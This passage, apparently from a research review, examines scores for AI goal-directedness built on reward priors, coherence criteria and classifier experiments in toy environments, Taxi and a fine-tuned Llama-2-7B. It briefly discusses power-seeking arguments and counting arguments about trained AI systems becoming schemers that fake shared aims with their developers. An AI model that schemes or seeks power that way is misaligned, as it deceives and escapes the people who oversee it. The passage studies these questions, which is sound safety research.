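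Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes a similar symmetry assumption. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another, so every rearrangement of its utilities should be equally likely. The paper uses decision trees with arbitrary utilities over final outcomes, and does not assume that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. It finds that power is useful for most goals in several senses, but that the available options often cannot be ranked by power. Turner and colleagues' theorems have a similar gap, because they apply only when one set of options contains a copy of another. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make this condition hard to meet. In MDPs with random transition probabilities, an exact match has probability zero.

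In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to inferring that many agents would do something because it would serve many goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other values count against it. In an MDP, a reward function can represent such values by penalising the robbery enough that it isn't optimal. How much this matters depends on how often the reward prior produces such penalties.

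## How the choice of reward distribution changes the score

Swap, the policy that changes state at every step in the two-state environment, can score anything from 0 to 2 under different reward priors. The score depends on whether the prior assigns rewards to states or to moves, on the shape of the distribution, and on how many rewards are zero.

### One policy under several priors

When γ is close to 1, the long-run average reward decides which policy is best. Let a and d be the rewards for staying in state 0 and state 1, b the reward for moving from 0 to 1, and c the reward for moving back. The system can settle in state 0 and earn a per step, settle in state 1 and earn d, or alternate between the states and average (b + c)/2. Go to 0 is optimal if a is the largest of these, Go to 1 if d is, and Swap if (b + c)/2 is. Stay is optimal only if a and d are almost equal, since otherwise leaving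 the state with the lower staying reward gives a higher long-run average. The share of reward functions that make Stay optimal therefore tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, under any continuous prior.

With independent state rewards, Swap scores 0, as it did at γ = 0.5.

With independent, uniform transition rewards, we can rescale the range to run from 0 to 1 without changing which policy is optimal. If circling earns m per step, a and d are both below m with probability m². The average of m² is the squared mean of m plus its variance:

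1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24.

This is Swap's share, and multiplying by the four policies gives a score of 7/6.

The share is below one third because the average of two rewards tends to lie nearer the middle of the range than a single reward, which makes it less likely to beat the better of two single rewards. Heavier tails weaken this effect. For normally distributed rewards, the share is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 30.4 per cent, and the score is 1.22. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that the average of two draws has the same distribution as a single draw. Circling, staying in 0 and staying in 1 are then equally likely to be best, so Swap has a share of 1/3 and scores 4/3.

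Skewed distributions also change the result. Suppose every transition has a cost drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. If circling costs an average of m per step, the probability that staying costs more than m in both states is e^(−2m). Since 2m is the sum of two independent costs, this probability averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and Swap scores exactly 1. If the same numbers are gains instead of costs, Swap scores 13/9.

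Now suppose one transition has a positive reward and the others have zero reward. If the reward is on either of the two moves, Swap is the only optimal policy, because the system has to go back before it can collect the reward again. Swap's share is therefore 1/2 and its score is 2.

If the single reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, negative rewards produce ties. When staying in state 0 has a negative reward, every policy that leaves state 0 avoids it, so Swap ties with Go to 1. When staying in state 1 has a negative reward, Swap ties with Go to 0. When a move has a negative reward, Swap isn't optimal. With random tie-breaking, Swap's share is 1/2 × 1/2 for positive rewards plus 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 for negative ones, or 3/8, and its score is 1.5.

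| Reward prior (γ close to 1) | Go to 0, Go to 1 (each) | Stay | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent state rewards | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Transition rewards, exponential costs | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Transition rewards, uniform | 1.42 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Transition rewards, normal | 1.39 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Transition rewards, Cauchy | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Transition rewards, exponential gains | 1.28 | 0 | 1.44 |
| One transition reward, either sign | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
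| One transition reward, positive | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In this table, Go to 0 and Go to 1 always score at least 1, and Stay scores at most 0.5. Swap's rank ranges from tied for last to first.

### Wentworth's criterion

Swap fails John Wentworth's test for coherence, which looks for values that fit a policy when there are no payoffs along the way. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) illustrates the test with a system that trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. Each trade implies that the new item is worth more than the old one, so the cookie would have to be worth more than itself. Swap makes the same kind of cycle with two items.

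Wentworth offers two ways to handle ties. The stricter version requires a policy to choose at random between equally valuable options, so a deterministic policy passes only if there are no ties. The looser version allows any choice between equal options but excludes the assignment that gives everything the same value. Swap fails both versions, but in an environment with a third, worse state, a policy that avoids that state and alternates between the other two passes the looser version and fails the stricter one.

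*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves a version of this idea for deterministic environments in which only the final state has value. Suppose a policy ends in X from one starting point when it could have reached Y, and ends in Y from another when it could have reached X. It can be optimal only if X and Y are equally valuable. If a chain of such reversals links all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. No other policies have this property. In the two-state environment, both Stay and Swap have it. The result extends to near-optimal policies, where a reversal implies that the two values differ by at most ε.

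The proof depends on there being no reward before the end. When Wentworth raised the test with Xu, Ngo and Soto, they said that every policy fits some value function. Wentworth replied that this is true only if every step can have its own payoff, and that such payoffs represent immediate rewards rather than long-range goals.

Whether Swap should fail therefore depends on what may count as a goal. Going back and forth makes sense for a shuttle bus that earns a fare for each crossing, and a prior on transition rewards includes rewards of that kind. Wentworth would classify the fare as a short-range objective, and any behaviour can satisfy some short-range objective. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* objects that there are other options besides pursuing a distant goal and behaving like a rock. A person may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act honourably at every step.

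Richard Ngo, a co-author of the first post, suggested a compromise: mark off a part of the environment that contains no rewards, and reward only the exits from it. This amounts to making some states terminal and putting rewards only there. We could then check three things about a policy:

- It always takes the shortest path to the terminal state it ends in.
- For any two terminal states, it goes to one of them unless the other is closer by at least some fixed number of steps.
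- These pairwise preferences add up to a ranking of all the terminal states.

Discounting limits how many extra steps a larger reward is worth. At γ = 0.9, a reward twice as large is worth up to six extra steps, because 0.9⁶ (0.53) is above one half and 0.9⁷ (0.48) is below it. So a policy that ends in different terminal states from different starting points may still be coherent. Ngo also wanted the measure to tolerate a few contradictions.

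Ngo treated rewards for staying in a state as equivalent to rewards for terminal states. In the two-state environment, this means setting b and c to zero. If a and d are always positive, Swap scores 0, in agreement with Wentworth. If a and d are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, both are negative a quarter of the time, and circling forever then avoids a loss. Swap therefore has a share of 1/4 and scores 1. Restricting rewards to terminal states rules out circling only if at least one of those states has a positive reward.

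Wentworth's test also depends on the environment. In a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Dylan Xu points out that every policy passes if no state can recur and only one path connects any two states. Text generation has this structure when each state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Every language model would then count as coherent, which Xu finds unsatisfying. The score G has a similar problem in the symmetrical trees discussed earlier, where every policy scores 1.

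### Sparse rewards

Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) is a prior that favours reward functions with few non-zero entries. For an environment with N transitions, Xu and Rivera define it as follows:

1. Choose a number k, either uniformly from 1 to N or fixed at 1 per cent of N.
2. Choose k different transitions at random.
3. Draw a reward between −1 and 1 for each of them, and set the rest to zero or near zero.
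4. Draw a policy that is optimal, or near-optimal, for the result.

They use the random k in the small environments. With ten states and four actions, N is 40, so 1 per cent would be less than one transition. The Taxi game has 3,000 state-action pairs, so 1 per cent is 30.

The follow-up post, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies* (2024), adds a variant called UUS, which puts rewards only on terminal states, much as Ngo suggested. The post describes sparse rewards as heavy-tailed, with a few positive rewards much larger than all the others. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* mentions another method, which draws rewards from a high-variance distribution and discards those below a threshold.

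The two-state environment has four transitions, so k runs from 1 to 4. With exact zeros and random tie-breaking, the scores are:

| Rewarded transitions (k) | Go to 0, Go to 1 (each) | Stay | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 4 (same as URS) | 1.42 | 0 | 1.17 |
| USS, with k uniform from 1 to 4 | 1.27 | 0.17 | 1.30 |

URS ranks Go to 0 and Go to 1 above Swap, while USS ranks Swap first. Sparsity alone doesn't penalise circling, because a reward function that rewards only one move is sparse, and circling is the best way to collect that reward repeatedly.

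Xu and Rivera use the ratio of USS to URS to isolate the effect of sparsity. In the two-state environment, the ratio is 1.12 for Swap and 0.89 for Go to 0 and Go to 1. For Stay, it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because Stay's share under URS tends to 0 while its share under USS doesn't. A policy can therefore have a high ratio even if it is rare under both priors. The ratio is useful evidence about sparsity only once another comparison has shown that the policy resembles those produced by reward maximisation.

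USS with a random k is also only mildly sparse. With N = 40, k averages 20.5, so about two of the four actions in each state carry a reward. The value of k is four or less only a tenth of the time.

Setting k to 1 would make the prior much sparser, but *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* warns that many policies would then score 0 in strongly connected environments, where the system can get from any state to any other. With one positive reward, an optimal policy must take a shortest route to the rewarded transition from every state. If these routes are always unique, each of the 40 possible rewards has one optimal policy, so at most 40 of the 1,048,576 policies can score above 0. Even if each of the other nine states had two equally short routes, at most 40 × 2⁹ = 20,480 policies could, or about 2 per cent of the total. If the environment is not strongly connected, the system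 can't reach the reward from some states, and all choices in those states are equally good.

Negative rewards change this result. If the only reward is a negative one for taking one action in one state, every policy that takes a different action in that state is optimal. Averaged over all possible placements of the negative reward, random tie-breaking selects every policy equally often, as UPS does. A policy's score with a single reward of either sign is therefore 1/2 plus half its score with a single positive reward. No policy scores below 1/2, and those that would score 0 with a single positive reward score 1/2.

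When actions tie, the scores depend on how the solver breaks the tie. A program that always returns the first-listed of the tied actions would inflate the scores of policies that use that action often. Near-zero rewards remove the exact ties, but their effect depends on γ. Suppose moving from 0 to 1 has a large negative reward and all the other rewards are tiny and random. At a moderate discount rate, the optimal policy never makes that move, and Go to 0 and Stay are equally likely to be optimal. If γ is close enough to 1, a slightly better reward for staying in state 1 eventually outweighs the penalty for moving there, and Go to 1 can become optimal. In the single-reward case, this lowers Stay's score from 0.5 to 0 and leaves Swap's at 1.5.

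### Dividing one state into several

Describing the same environment in more detail can also change the score. In the fork, going left leads to T0 and is optimal for 1/3 of reward functions when γ is close to 1. Suppose T0 represents a robot parking in a garage, and the modeller splits it into three states, one for each parking bay. Going left now leads to a choice of three terminal states, while going right still leads to a choice of two. If all five have independent rewards from the same distribution, going left is optimal with probability 3/5. The average score of the policies that go left rises from 2/3 to 6/5, and the average score of those that go right falls from 4/3 to 4/5.

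If the robot could always choose its bay, it has no new abilities. The change in probability comes from assuming that rewards differ as much between bays as between the garage and the other destinations. If the bays always share a single reward, the probability returns to 1/3. If they share a reward half the time and have independent rewards otherwise, it is 7/15. With 98 bays and independent rewards, it would be 98 per cent.

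The same applies to Swap, which scores 0 under independent state rewards. If the modeller adds the last move to the description of each state, there are four states and 16 policies, and state rewards work like transition rewards. With uniform rewards, Swap's share becomes 7/24 and its score 16 × 7/24 = 14/3. This is four times its score under transition rewards, because the larger environment adds policies that respond to the last move. None of these added policies has a positive share when γ is close to 1.

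### The dispute over indifference

A uniform distribution is a common way to represent ignorance. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies* defends uniform reward sampling as a baseline with minimal assumptions, but calls it "not very theoretically elegant". In the first post, Xu, Ngo and Soto call their model "somewhat hacky" and say they don't know the most principled way to choose k. Xu and Rivera present the uniform distribution as one example of a reward prior.

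The philosophical objection is that there is no single way to make a distribution uniform. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, raise it against the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals would lead an AI system to scheme than not. A schemer pretends to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. They reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. They cite a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the other sums wrong, yet trained networks do learn to add.

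They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints uniformly, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint from the whole disc. Swap's scores of 0 and 7/6 come from a similar choice between uniform state rewards and uniform transition rewards.

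This objection applies less to G than to the argument about scheming, because G is a definition and doesn't predict which goals training will produce. G even depends on the difference between two uses of indifference. UPS applies it to policies and URS to reward functions, and if the two always gave the same result, every policy would score 1. The objection applies in full when someone reads p = G/(G + 1) as the probability that a real system pursues a goal. That reading assumes that systems with goals get them by a uniform draw, but real systems get them through training.

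Belrose and Pope consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted principle of indifference, which allows a uniform prior only over whatever explains the rest. If a system's goal explains its behaviour, a uniform prior over reward functions might be acceptable, but one over policies would not be. They reject this defence of a uniform prior over reward functions because they think talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour. Belrose later added that this point about goals was a fallback, since the counting argument already fails if indifference is invalid.

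In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are equivalent. A short specification leaves more bits free, so a larger number of complete bit strings contain it, and counting bit strings therefore favours simple hypotheses. On this view, counting doesn't predict that networks will fail to generalise. Another commenter asks why counting is needed once we weight hypotheses by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess at the bias is wrong. The answer was that any calculation over a finite set of possibilities is a weighted count, which always needs some set of weights. A policy's share is also a weighted count, so the dispute is about how to justify the weights.

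A different defence, in the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, is that AI goals friendly to humans take up a tiny part of the space under almost any measure that doesn't have specific information built into it. The post's author calls this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and gives an example from biology. Most possible DNA sequences for an organism as intelligent as a mouse might produce legless blobs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but says it is weaker when the count is further from how systems are actually trained. For the two-state policies, agreement between measures would support a low score for Stay but no conclusion about Swap.

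### Permutations, simplicity and several priors

One possible remedy is to follow Turner and colleagues and look for results that hold for most rearrangements of any reward prior. For Swap, we can check every case by assigning four different rewards to the transitions in all possible ways. Swap is optimal when the average reward on the two moves exceeds each of the other two rewards.

If the moves have the best and second-best rewards, Swap is always optimal. If they have the best and third-best, or the best and worst, Swap is optimal when their average exceeds the second-best reward. If they don't include the best reward, Swap is never optimal. Swap is therefore optimal for one, two or three of the six pairs, which gives it a score of 2/3, 4/3 or 2. With rewards of 10, 9, 1 and 0, the score is 2/3, and with rewards of 10, 2, 1 and 0, it is 2.

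Any continuous prior that treats the four transitions alike gives an average of these cases, so Swap's score lies between 2/3 and 2, and the scores of Go to 0 and Go to 1 lie between 1 and 5/3. This argument doesn't require a particular distribution, but it doesn't show whether Swap scores above or below 1. It also doesn't help us choose between state and transition rewards, because Swap scores 0 under every rearrangement of unequal state rewards.

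A simplicity prior would replace equal weights with weights based on description length. One problem is that a universal prior makes the score measure only how compressible a policy is. Another is that the score depends on the language used for the descriptions. "Reward every move" is short in a language with a word for moving, but longer in one that only has words for states. Belrose and Pope argue that if a language is efficient because it gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, "simple" is just another word for "likely". *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* suggests in a footnote a more concrete standard for neural networks, under which a reward function is simple if the network can learn it easily. This would tie the prior to training, but would require finding out which reward functions a given network learns easily.

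The most practical remedy is to report scores under several priors. Each prior needs its own sample of solved reward functions and, in larger environments, its own classifier, but differences between the scores can be informative. For example, Swap scores 0 with state rewards and 7/6 with uniform transition rewards, so its behaviour makes sense as pursuing a goal only if the moves themselves can be rewarded.

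## Experiments with trained classifiers

Xu, Rivera and their colleagues tested the score in 2024 on random ten-state environments, the Taxi game and a language model. In the ten-state environments they could follow the definitions of URS, USS and UPS exactly. In Taxi they had to use trained policies instead of optimal ones, and for the language model they used training losses instead of reward functions.

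### Random environments with ten states

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 deterministic environments with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Every state had a self-loop, an action that leaves the system where it is. Half of the policies came from USS and half from UPS, and a classifier was trained to distinguish the two groups without the rewards as input.

They tried a neural network with three layers of 64 units and logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights and turns the total into a probability. The inputs came from three sets of features:

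- The raw policy, as a list of action numbers, with the transition table and the discount rate.
- The number of steps the policy takes to enter a loop from each state, and the length of that loop.
- Whether the policy stays put in each state, and the number of out-arrows, meaning states reachable in one step, from the states it visits.

Self-loops were the best predictor, followed by out-arrows and the distance to a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and the neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression. Policies were less likely to be optimal if they stayed put in more states, and more likely if they had more out-arrows. Results were similar with URS in place of USS.

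A rough calculation for URS shows why self-loops are informative. If each state has only one self-loop, a random policy stays put in 2.5 of the ten states on average. An optimal policy stays only where staying gives nearly as much reward as the best loop it can reach. The highest of the ten rewards for staying averages 0.82, and at γ = 0.9 staying is usually worthwhile only if it gives more than about 0.75 per step. Only one in eight of these rewards is that high, so an optimal policy typically stays in one or two states. Guessing that a policy is optimal whenever it stays in fewer than two states would be right nearly 70 per cent of the time.

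The raw policy is much harder to use as input, even though it and the transition table together contain all the relevant information. Logistic regression gives each action number and each transition its own weight, but whether the agent stays put depends on the combination of the two.

These classifiers estimated the score, averaged over policies with the same features, because both sets of policies came from the procedures in the definition. But the most useful clue depended on the design of the environments. Xu and Rivera found it harder to train a classifier on the less structured random environments discussed earlier.

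In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto regard fewer self-loops and more out-arrows as signs of power-seeking, and take their correlation with the score as evidence that it captures something relevant to AI risk. In these environments, however, a policy may leave a state only because staying there gives low reward. They acknowledge that moving to a high-reward area may differ from changing the environment in a high-impact way, which seems more relevant to risk.

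The classifiers could not distinguish USS from URS. Xu, Ngo and Soto found this a little surprising, since the classifiers could distinguish either one from UPS. But they also found that USS and URS gave nearly equal results, which is enough to explain the failure. If both make a policy three times as likely as UPS does, the policy is equally likely under both, and there is no difference for a classifier to detect. The sparse reward functions were also only mildly sparse. Xu, Ngo and Soto thought that detecting anything less than an extreme difference in sparsity would require a more complicated environment, a better classifier or both.

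### Training policies for the Taxi game

Taxi comes from Gym, OpenAI's collection of test environments, and takes place on a five-by-five grid. It has 500 states and six actions: four moves, pick up and drop off. A correct delivery earns 20 points, an illegal pick-up or drop-off loses 10, and every other step loses 1.

Xu and Rivera trained their policies with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and corrects the estimates during play. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate. They trained 50 policies on URS rewards and 50 on USS rewards, each for 10,000 episodes (games). The rewards depended on the state, and under USS only about five of the 500 states had substantial rewards.

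The classifiers were graph convolutional networks, which combine information about each state with information about neighbouring states. With enough training, their loss on policies kept back for testing fell below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A loss that low is very unlikely to be luck, so the two sets of policies differed systematically.

However, the test sets contained at most about 20 policies, and Xu and Rivera kept every classifier with a test loss below 0.6 for further experiments. A classifier that always gives the right answer a probability of 55 per cent has a loss of 0.6. They also tried logistic regression on the raw policy, but it overfitted, which is unsurprising with 500 inputs and only 100 policies.

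To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers applied them to policies produced in other ways. They first did this in the follow-up post of April 2024, where the results were mostly favourable. The October paper used a different kind of sparse reward and longer training, and the main results changed:

| | April post | Xu and Rivera, October |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | On terminal states only | On 1 per cent of all states |
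| Training of each policy | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Policies trained on Taxi's normal reward | Rated as sparse, but less so beyond 10,000 episodes | Rated as dense, however long they trained |
| The same policies with 70 to 80 actions changed to create loops | Rated as less coherent | Rated about the same |

The decline after 10,000 episodes was already a warning sign, because longer training should bring a policy closer to the optimum. The researchers worried that classifying a model might take about as much computation as training it. The classifiers were also hard to train, and only about one run in eight converged.

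The choice of sparse rewards may explain why the two studies disagree about ordinary Taxi policies. A game of Taxi ends early only when the taxi delivers the passenger, so the terminal states are deliveries. If the April post used these terminal states, a positive reward on one of them trained the policy to do almost exactly what Taxi's normal reward does. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise deliveries rather than sparse goals in general.

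In October, the rewarded states could be anywhere, and a policy could usually collect the same reward repeatedly by staying put or circling, whereas a delivery in Taxi is rewarded only once. Xu and Rivera suggest that this difference is why their classifiers rated Taxi policies as dense. They also found that the ratings depended on the degree of sparsity. When USS rewarded 10 per cent of the states, all the test policies were rated significantly closer to the sparse class.

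The April post also considered CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. Its states are continuous, so the system almost never returns to exactly the same one. Rewarding states at random therefore gives almost every new state its own random reward, which makes the sparse procedure indistinguishable from URS. The researchers proposed dividing the states into a finite number of groups but did not try it.

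### What the Taxi classifiers measured

Several of Xu and Rivera's tests suggest that the classifiers mostly measured how often a policy stays put. In one test, they took ordinary Taxi policies and replaced about half of the actions that stayed put, chosen at random, with actions that moved the taxi. They had reasoned that near-optimal policies should stay in high-reward states, but the altered policies looked even more like URS policies than the originals did.

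Changing 70 to 80 actions was meant to make the policies fail Wentworth's criterion, which looks for consistent values without payoffs along the way. The change affected about 15 per cent of the states and left the ratings roughly the same. Xu and Rivera then changed every action, adding one to even action numbers and subtracting one from odd ones. In Taxi's numbering, this turns south moves into north moves and east moves into west moves, and swaps pick up and drop off. Policies that used pick up or drop off to stay put still stayed put. A taxi that had headed for its passenger would now head away, but the ratings again did not change.

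Xu and Rivera call this strong evidence that the classifiers were not measuring anything like Wentworth's criterion, and suggest that they were measuring how often a policy stays put. In Taxi, picking up and dropping off usually do nothing and many moves run into walls, so a random policy stays put in about half of the states and would be easy to recognise this way. The classifiers' design may have encouraged this shortcut. Each network had only two layers, so it could combine information only from nearby states, which would have made a policy's long-range route hard to detect.

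Another possible explanation is that the classifiers detect traces of the training procedure. For the comparison of URS with UPS, Xu and Rivera tested Taxi policies trained for only ten episodes, and the classifiers still rated them strongly as URS. Gym normally ends a Taxi episode after 200 steps, so ten episodes allow at most 2,000 updates to a table with 3,000 entries. Such a policy is unlikely to be near-optimal for Taxi's reward, but it may already differ from a random policy in ways unrelated to goals.

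For example, a classifier could tell URS from UPS using only the 100 states, out of 500, in which the passenger is already at the destination. No game starts or continues from these states, so Q-learning never updates their values. If the table starts at zero and ties go to the first action, every trained policy takes that action in all 100 states, while a random policy takes it in about 17.

Xu and Rivera knew of the general problem and tried to prevent it by producing half of the URS and USS policies with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses actions by simulating many possible continuations. This makes it harder for a classifier to tell USS from URS by a quirk of Q-learning. It helps less in the comparison with UPS, because UPS policies are random and neither method produces them.

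They also expected tree search to produce especially goal-directed policies, since researchers often cite it as an example of what a goal-directed system does internally. The classifiers rated these policies about the same as ordinary Taxi policies, but less confidently. Classifiers with a higher test loss tended to rate them lower.

Another possibility is that Wentworth's criterion is a poor standard for Taxi policies. To check this, Xu and Rivera trained a policy on Taxi's normal reward. Every 400 episodes, they measured the gap between the estimated value of an action and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Under the criterion, the gap should be close to zero, but it grew with training. They concluded that the criterion is a very strong assumption.

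The growth in the gap is much weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that Taxi gives rewards before the end of an episode. In a fully trained table, the gap equals the immediate reward. Ignoring signs, this is 1 point for a move in Taxi and usually 10 for a pick-up or drop-off, so the average across the four moves and two other actions is about 4. If the table starts at zero, so does the gap, and it has to grow as the estimates become more accurate.

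In the main text, Xu and Rivera conclude that their classifiers measure a consistent property, goal-directedness, and do not overfit to confounding variables. In the appendix, they call the Taxi tests inconclusive and describe the unchanged ratings as negative evidence about generalisation. The Taxi results support the appendix more closely. The low test loss shows that the classifiers could separate two sets of trained policies, but reversing every move in a policy should have changed any reasonable measure of whether it pursues a goal.

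### Sparse and dense losses in a language model

In the third experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training text came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

Fine-tuning of this kind uses cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The dense version averaged the loss over all the tokens in a text, while the sparse version used only one or ten random tokens. A classifier then learned to distinguish the two kinds of model by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

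Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, Orca-Math. It rated the one-token models as the most sparse, the ten-token models as less sparse and the dense models as the least. A classifier trained only on ten-token and dense models also rated one-token models as the most sparse. Xu and Rivera report accuracy above 70 per cent for the dense loss, and accuracy rose as fine-tuning continued. Repeating the experiments with a different random seed made little difference.

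The two kinds of training therefore affect the activations differently, and the difference carries over to another set of problems. The transfer is narrow, since both sets consist of school mathematics and all the models started from Llama-2-7B. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have not shown transfer between different types of model, and that the classifiers may be overfitting to their fine-tuning process.

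A larger problem is that a sparse token loss has little in common with a sparse reward function. Suppose a text has three tokens with losses of 1, 2 and 6. The dense loss is their average, 3. A one-token loss is 1, 2 or 6 with equal probability, so its average is also 3. Both push the model towards the same predictions on average, with more noise in the sparse version. But making a reward function sparse usually changes which policies are optimal. In Taxi, for example, a policy trained on rewards in five states has different states to reach than one trained on rewards in all 500.

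The model also doesn't have to plan for a later reward. At each selected position, the preceding text is fixed, and the loss depends on the probability the model gives the correct next token. In an MDP, the system's actions determine which states it reaches, and it may have to give up a reward now to collect a larger one later. This far-sightedness was the reason for studying sparse rewards.

Xu and Rivera don't make entirely clear which tokens they used. Their definition and the code printed in the paper use random tokens, but their explanation of the code refers to the last ones. A loss on the final tokens of a worked solution would be somewhat closer to a reward for the answer.

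Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning use "sparse" in yet another way. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rewards a correct final answer and gives every token in the solution the same credit. The paper calls rewards dense if they give separate credit to intermediate steps. A sparse reward therefore still affects every token in the solution, whereas Xu and Rivera's sparse loss ignores all but one or ten tokens.

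The classifier may simply have detected how much training signal each model received. A one-token loss uses far fewer tokens than a dense loss on the same texts, and the ratings followed the number of tokens. Training a dense model on fewer texts, so that it learns from as many tokens as a sparse one, would test this. If the classifier rated that model as sparse too, it would be detecting the amount of signal.

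Xu and Rivera also applied the one-token classifier to a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The classifier labelled the model as sparse with about 66 per cent accuracy, which they describe as a tentative result. They count DPO as sparse because it makes only one update per sequence of text. But the DPO loss depends on the probability of every token in both responses, so in terms of tokens it is closer to the dense loss.

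The 66 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A classifier that labelled two thirds of all unfamiliar activations as sparse would produce the same figure. The April post included a guess that DPO models would not look very coherent, because DPO doesn't use an explicit reward function. The result would count against that guess if the sparse rating measured coherence, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

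### Later tests

There appears to be no published replication of these experiments as of December 2026. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ran the closest later test in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they criticise the idea of detecting goals from a model's internal states. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance.

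Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since the failure may come from using raw weights as the input, much as the raw policy was a poor input in the ten-state environments. Linear networks with several layers can have very different weights and produce exactly the same outputs, but multiplying a network's layers together gives a single set of weights that shows what the network does. Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier used activations as its input and did find a difference.

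In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these difficulties by choosing the goal themselves. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a marked square in a grid, and trained classifiers to read the positions of the agent and the goal from its activations, which they could check against the actual grid. By contrast, the labels "sparse" and "dense" in Xu and Rivera's experiment only describe how a model was trained, so they aren't enough to confirm that it has a goal.

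Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's behaviour depended on irrelevant details. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference to its performance, but adding a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers could identify these moves as mistakes because they knew the goal. Otherwise, a policy that collects keys might look like one whose goal is to collect keys.

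*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) includes a test much like the one that the Taxi classifiers failed. Its measure depends on how well the pursuit of some utility function predicts a policy's actions. In small environments, the researchers made a policy steadily worse by replacing more of its actions with random ones, raising the probability of replacement from 0.1 to 0.9. The measure fell towards zero as the policy became more random, even when they did not specify the utility function in advance.

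## Whether a high score means that a policy pursues a goal

A perfect classifier would compute G exactly, but a high G might still not indicate a goal. Experiments alone can't settle this, because researchers have no agreed set of policies that they know to be goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge the problem. They add that a classifier that merely recognised well-trained policies would assume what they want to test, namely that such training produces goal-directed systems. The case for the score therefore rests on an argument:

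1. A goal-directed policy does well under many reward functions.
2. A policy chosen at random does not.
3. So a policy that does well under far more reward functions than a random one is probably goal-directed.

### Doing well under many reward functions

Xu and Rivera support the opening premise by saying that a goal-directed policy should generalise across states and tasks. To do that, it would have to adapt to new circumstances and probably choose actions for their consequences. These are abilities of a system that can pursue different goals at different times. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) represents such a system as a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the requested goal as an input and can act differently for each one. Each policy that G scores is a single list of actions and doesn't take a goal as an input.

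In the earlier environment with five starting states and four shared terminal states, one system might go to whichever terminal state its user requests, while another can only go to terminal state A. The first can maximise any state reward, and the second can maximise only the quarter that are highest at A. But when the user requests A, both systems follow the same policy and so get the same score, 256.

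Xu and Rivera also suggest that a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable, meaning that someone could redirect it by changing its reward. This seems backwards, because a policy that is optimal for two reward functions remains optimal when one replaces the other, so its behaviour need not change. The retargetable part is the procedure that turns reward functions into policies, such as the solver in URS. A high score is better evidence that a policy came from such a procedure than that the policy itself is flexible.

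The premise also fails for some policies that clearly pursue a goal. In the fork, a system whose goal is to reach T0 scores 2/3 by going straight there, which is less than the average random policy scores. In the corridor at γ = 0.5, always stepping right is the best way to reach a reward in the last state, but it scores 0.02.

A defender can reply that the premise describes a tendency, since policies from URS always score at least as high on average as policies from UPS. In the fork, the average is 10/9 for URS and 1 for UPS. But a third of the URS policies in the fork go left and score below 1, so a low score is poor evidence that a system has no goal.

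### Alternatives to a random policy

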